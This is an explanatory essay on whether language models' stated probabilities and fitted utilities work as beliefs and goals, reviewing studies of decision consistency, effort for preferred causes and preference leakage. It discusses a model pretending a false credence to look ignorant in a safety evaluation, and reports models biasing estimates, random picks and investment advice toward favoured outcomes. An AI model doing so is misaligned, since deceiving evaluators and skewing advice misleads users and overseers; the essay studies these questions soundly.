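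The design makes this reading plausible, since 12 of the 13 decisions come with a threshold, odds or relative costs. A model could write that the risk is about 15%, note that the threshold is 10%, and recommend screening. But models also use their estimates without being told how. Smolin and Wilder's plain questions gave no such rule, and the strongest models still came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed level of z. The medical prompts in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* gave none either, and the choices were strictly monotone in nine of 16 combinations. However, both sets of prompts still asked for a medical judgement, and any competent adviser would consult the risk when making one.

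Training can produce the procedure that the sceptic describes. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave small models of up to 12 billion parameters decisions from 20 fields, with stated costs for each type of error. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same answer. Stating the costs also shifted their probabilities by around 0.2 more than random variation would explain, although the cost of treating a patient is no evidence about whether the patient is ill.

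The researchers then trained each model on examples in which it repeats its own earlier probability and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. After training with written-out calculations, three of the models made the wrong choice less than 2% of the time on familiar types of problem. If a model has had training like this, its success on matched prompts is evidence that the training worked, but much weaker evidence of what the model would do without it. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of this training a commercial model has had.

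Transfer to new wordings is more informative, because the trained models did worst on it. Those trained to give short answers still made the wrong choice 16% to 43% of the time when the costs were presented in a form absent from their training. A second experiment in the same study is a clearer test of whether a model is weighing the costs. In half of the problems, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as how many minutes the treatment takes. A model that understood the decision would recognize that it could no longer be made. Models with no special training, answering without reasoning, correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, only 11% to 43% of the time.

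The rival reading also predicts that a model will apply its estimate whenever a prompt clearly requires it. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) found that capable models did change their advice about emergency care when the stated stakes changed, so the same predictions could support quite different policies. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models deciding whether to answer a question did not adjust to the stated stakes.

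In one test, ten models earned one point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, and lost between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of λ, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 10 calls for 91% confidence. On very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini was 67% confident on average. Yet it almost always answered, and only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain were the best choice given its stated confidence. The size of the penalty hardly affected any model's willingness to answer. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding also made almost no difference.

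The models had a score and an instruction and failed to combine them, which counts equally against the rival reading and the claim that stated confidence is a belief that guides action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real confidence may fit its decisions better than the confidence it states. Alternatively, training may have made answering such a strong habit that no penalty in a prompt can shift it. A near-rational agent can have such a habit, since the penalty C may represent reluctance to depart from a default policy. An agent could then be rational under the theorem even though its beliefs make almost no practical difference. Under either explanation, good predictions about kidney screening don't guarantee that a model will act on its uncertainty about its own answers.

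A model's stated confidence can also agree with its decisions because the confidence reflects the decision, rather than the decision following from the confidence. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models' stated confidence is more closely related to whether they go on to answer or abstain than to whether they are right. In one test, GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the questions under a cautious prompt and 35% under a neutral one, and the pattern held under both. If stated confidence partly expresses how committed a model is to answering, it will predict the model's choices well without being a good estimate of the truth. Smolin and Wilder's check against the truth gives some protection, since it shows that decisions add little information about the truth beyond what z contains. But a z that mostly reflected commitment could also pass that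 check if the decisions contained no better information about the truth.

The rival reading seems right about how the models probably handle most of the matched prompts, but it isn't a strong objection to calling z a belief in Smolin and Wilder's sense. An estimate of how likely something is, formed in response to evidence and then used to guide bets, votes and recommendations, does much of what people expect a belief to do. The rival reading is a stronger objection to any suggestion that the model cares about the outcome.

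### Sincerity and the model's own goals

Suppose a model always states half of its real credence, writing 0.2 when its credence is 0.4 and 0.3 when it is 0.6. It passes both tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Doubling the stated number recovers the credence, so the number contains all the information in the credence and sufficiency holds. Halving also keeps the cases in the same order, so monotonicity holds. Some other near-rational agent, with different utilities, would act the same way and really have the halved credences. Without assumptions about utility, the tests can therefore confirm the order of a model's credences but not their size.

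The matched prompts are a better test because they fix the odds. If this model acted on its real credence, it would accept a 2-to-1 bet once the stated probability reached 1/6 instead of 1/3, and Smolin and Wilder would see the discrepancy. Their strongest models began accepting bets close to the correct threshold, so a systematic gap between what those models state and what they act on is unlikely in these tasks.

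But a model could also act on the false number. It might privately judge a player to be the werewolf, want to protect that player, and give every answer as though the probability were low. Its reports, bets and votes would then all agree, and z would be the pretended credence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* warns that its tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. The check against the truth might catch a deceiver whose actions reveal what it knows, but not one that ignores its private knowledge in every answer. The models in these experiments had no apparent reason to pretend, and nothing suggests that they did. In a safety evaluation, though, a model might have something to gain by appearing ignorant.

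Neither method identifies a model's own goals. The tests of sufficiency and monotonicity have the great advantage of allowing any utility function, but for the same reason we can't tell from a pass which one the model has. In the matched prompts, the experimenters supply the utilities. The plain questions come closest to identifying the model's goals. If a model recommends screening from z = 0.1 upwards, it treats a missed case of kidney disease as nine times as bad as a needless screening. That ratio may be the model's own preference or its estimate of a careful doctor's preference, and its recommendations would be the same either way.

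## Whether fitted preferences predict what a model does elsewhere

Utilities fitted to a model's pairwise choices leave the same doubt about whose preferences the model is expressing. One way to reduce that doubt is to test whether preferences measured in one setting predict the model's behaviour in another.

If fitted preferences predict a model's answers to more questions of the same kind, that is weak evidence that the model has a goal, since Gemma's answers about city populations would pass the same test. But someone who wants to save lives may choose the life-saving option in a questionnaire, give money, advise friends to give, and take more care over a grant application when lives depend on it. The goal helps to explain these activities because they have little else in common.

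A good test outside the questionnaire first measures the model's preferences in separate conversations, then varies only the outcome that the model's work would bring about. The experimenter doesn't tell the model to act on its preferences, because an obedient model would then pass even if its preferences normally had no effect. If the behaviour stays the same across outcomes, the experimenter has to show that something else could have changed it.

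### Writing for a cause

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman designed such a test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies, saving animals, and saving people of various religions and nationalities. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and were almost always higher for saving more people of one nationality than for saving fewer.

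Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The researchers described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two texts without knowing about the outcomes.

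Leaving out ties, the judges preferred the high-utility text 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Any effect would be even smaller with ties counted, because only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs had a winner. Even at 53.6%, the high-utility text would have won about 25% of all pairs and the low-utility text about 21%.

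The same result could come from judges who can't tell good writing from bad, or from tasks on which quality hardly varies. To check, Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt:

| Text the judges might prefer | Text they compared it with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a high-utility outcome | Written for a low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Written after a plea for maximum effort | Written without the plea | 76.8% |
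| Written as a "world-class" writer | Written as a "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Written for a harmful cause | Written with no cause mentioned | 40.5% |

The plea for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made essays 17 words longer on average and failure reports 66 words longer, while high-utility outcomes added 0.3 and 1.6 words. The harmful causes, such as research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups, are the closest comparison because they also appeared as the outcome the sponsor would fund. Some models refused to write for them. After the researchers removed the refusals, the remaining texts were still worse than those written for no cause.

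Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate it. In *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the study, Ackerman adds that we should assume these models have no desires until there is evidence that they do.

### Other explanations for the null result

The models already seem to do their best on some standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, where a plea for effort did not raise scores. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the success rate was 57.7% with a high-utility outcome at stake, 59.5% with a low-utility one and 57.3% with none. But the models were not doing their best on the writing tasks, since a plea for effort produced better texts than an ordinary prompt did. Texts written with a high-utility outcome at stake were no better than those from the ordinary prompt, winning 48.6% of comparisons.

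The improvement from a plea for effort also answers a subtler objection. Most of the low-utility outcomes are good ones, such as saving a single person. If effort has no downside for a model, it should do its best for any outcome it wants at all, and its essay should be no better when the outcome is saving a thousand people than when it is saving one. But if models were already doing their best, the plea would not have improved their essays.

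But the plea does not show that models can adjust their effort to an *incentive*. A model may treat "produce the strongest essay you are capable of" as a specification, like a request for a longer essay, and write its standard essay when that instruction is absent. A commenter on the post suggested that post-training might break the link between quality and stated preferences. A preference could then guide a model's choices but be unable to affect how well it writes.

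A model might also doubt that a sponsor would save 1,000 lives because of an essay. Ackerman replied that harmful causes in the same kind of prompt did change the writing, and that when models reasoned before answering, they seemed to accept the scenario much more often than to suspect it. The first reply is weaker, because training against harmful requests might make a model write worse whether or not it believed in the sponsor.

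The harmful causes also suggest a limit to the conclusion. The models would presumably rank bioweapons research very low, so an outcome they disfavoured apparently did lead to worse work. Zhou and Ackerman divided their main comparisons into ten groups by the size of the utility gap. The high-utility text did best in the group with the largest gap, where it won 57.3% of the time. According to the post, this result came entirely from the political policies and seems to reflect worse writing for the disliked ones. One group out of ten is not much evidence, and there was no general trend. Still, a model might withhold effort from outcomes it rejects without making any extra effort for those it likes. We can't use fitted utilities to find where rejection begins, because they have no natural zero.

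### Advice, refusals and test scores

Fitted utilities predict behaviour better when the behaviour is itself a choice. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) asked models free-text questions and checked how often they chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, so the utilities describe more than a habit of replying "A" or "B". But a model that ranked outcomes by how good most people would find them could also pass this test.

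Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested several kinds of behaviour in five frontier models, which they call A to E. They asked each model which of two possible recipients of donations it preferred, for all pairs of 72 recipients. They also had it rank 36 of the recipients directly, and the two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.91 in every model. In separate conversations they then measured the following:

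| Behaviour | Rank correlation with preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Giving advice instead of refusing | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions that earn money for a recipient | 0.64 and 0.55 in two models, −0.24 in a third, no clear relation in two |

The first of these is barely a new test, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question when both concern good causes. Any scale that determined the answer to one, such as a recipient's reputation, would probably determine the answer to the other.

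Refusals are more informative, because a model that declines to answer isn't ranking anything. Yet a recipient's controversial reputation could both lower its rank and make a model refuse to discuss it. The reasons models gave fit this explanation. Models C, D and E cited neutrality in 27–30% of refusals concerning the least-preferred quarter of recipients, compared with 1–2% for the most-preferred quarter.

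The reading test is closest to the writing competition. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers would help a user win money for a recipient. Model C had the strongest correlation, but its accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipient to 89.5% for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation can be high despite the small effect because averaging over thousands of questions removes most of the noise. Model D, by contrast, was slightly less accurate and refused more often when a recipient it preferred would benefit.

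The researchers found no significant effect on longer tasks, in which the models used tools to answer research questions or solve hacking exercises. But they compared only the five most-preferred and five least-preferred recipients, with five attempts at each task. For the 16 hacking exercises, that gives 400 attempts per group. If a model succeeds 80% of the time, chance alone could easily produce a difference of five percentage points, so an effect as small as the one on the reading questions would be indistinguishable from chance.

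Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and did not look for deliberate underperformance. They think their results probably reflect associations learned in training, and suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress the effect of preferences when a user needs a task done well.

### Preferences that show through instructions

A preference is harder to dismiss as obedience if it affects an answer the user wanted to be neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100 and, in other conversations, to pick between two of them at random. An activity's rating correlated at 0.82 with how often GPT-5.5 picked it. When the model had a clock it could use as a source of random numbers, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the reading meant after seeing it. With a coin-flipping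 tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

The ratings therefore predict choices that the instructions were supposed to keep free of preference. GPT-5.5 might have been picking what it thought best for the user. When the researchers also had models rate what was best for the user, those ratings were very similar to the models' ratings of what they liked, although the liking ratings usually predicted the choices better.

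Betley and colleagues also found that a donation can affect a model's answers, which makes it less likely that models ignore such scenarios. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. An estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad one. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when no donation was at stake, so an unbiased model's estimates should fall on the good side half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on that side about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

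This is compatible with the result of the writing competition. In this experiment, a model can help the good cause just by giving a different number, whereas in the competition it would have to write better. The experiment also relied on the words "good" and "bad" instead of utilities fitted beforehand. The bias doesn't come specifically from concern for charity, since it was about as strong as in any other version when the only consequence was that the user and a friend might have to run 200 metres naked.

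Other tests in the same study come closer to circularity. When the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Betley and colleagues attribute this to a preference for Anthropic, but they infer the preference from this behaviour and from similar biases in career advice and grading. Agreement between the tasks supports their explanation, but they did not predict the result from a separate measurement of the preference.

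One exploratory experiment did measure effort. The researchers told models to send bitcoin to a recipient using a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts each model made before it stopped. Separately, the models rated how much they would like a donation to each recipient. The correlation between the rating and the average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

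This is the best evidence that preferences can affect effort as well as choices. But with about 15 recipients, a correlation of 0.5 would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty, so only Claude's result is reasonably clear. Caution could also explain that result, because the recipients included political campaigns and the Chinese Communist Party, and a model wary of a payment may both rate it low and treat an error as a good reason to stop.

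### Choices with consequences

Another approach is to make a model carry out the option it chooses. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, then do the one they picked. For a given length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

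Wang and colleagues compare this design to economic experiments in which people receive what they choose. The comparison assumes that a model cares which task it does, which is much of what we want to find out. It is also unclear what a model would count as a drawback. In an experiment where models read letters, *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 sometimes passed up the more productive option to pause and reflect, and described this reflection as good for its own learning.

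*AI Revealed Preferences* also found that what models write freely helps predict which questions they choose to answer. The researchers let models write whatever they liked, used language models to construct questions that would elicit similar writing, and mixed these with real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred to answer the constructed questions. Part of the effect may come from style, though, because the study also found that models prefer well-written questions in general.

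*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether preferences measured in one setting predict a model's choices in another. It used 15 standard instruments from behavioural economics and psychology to estimate how much weight a model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The model then played three games in which a player can gain at the expense of the group, for instance by taking more from a shared resource. The preferences estimated from the standard instruments did not consistently predict play, but a statistical model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others.

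This is evidence that something is stable across the games, but not necessarily preferences. The statistical model also includes habits, such as repeating the previous move, and these could be what carries over from one game to another. Abels and colleagues also gave the players personas with different priorities, so some of the stability may come from following the same instructions in each game.

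Medical decisions show a similar gap between what models report and what they do. Yamin and colleagues also asked models to report their costs for a particular patient rather than for the task in general, but this helped little. The costs DeepSeek-R1 reported this way matched only 32% of its decisions.

### Leanings and goals

In these experiments, fitted utilities predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. If one outcome has a much higher fitted utility than another, the model will probably also favour that outcome when it gives advice or answers an open question. The model may refuse less often to help with that outcome, and some models will favour it even when they are supposed to choose at random. There is much less reason to expect a model to do better work for that outcome, since the effects on quality and accuracy have been absent, tiny or inconsistent.

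A person who wanted an outcome would normally both choose it and work for it. "The model leans towards this outcome when it has to pick" therefore describes most of the evidence better than "the model has this goal". A leaning can still do harm. If many people ask the same model where to donate, a consistent bias in its advice could redirect a lot of money, even if the model would never work towards that.

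The evidence about effort may also depend on which models researchers test. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most capable models of the time because of cost, but the persistence experiment used three of them. Repeating the writing competition with those three would show whether they respond to incentives that weaker models don't, or whether persistence and quality are different.

Persistence is also only part of what people mean by pursuing a goal. An agent that wants an outcome should look for another route when one is closed. The models in the bitcoin experiment had only one way to send the money, so we can't tell from the number of attempts whether they were trying to get money to the recipient or just to complete the instruction. A better experiment would offer a second route that the instructions don't mention, and test whether models use it more often for the recipients they prefer.
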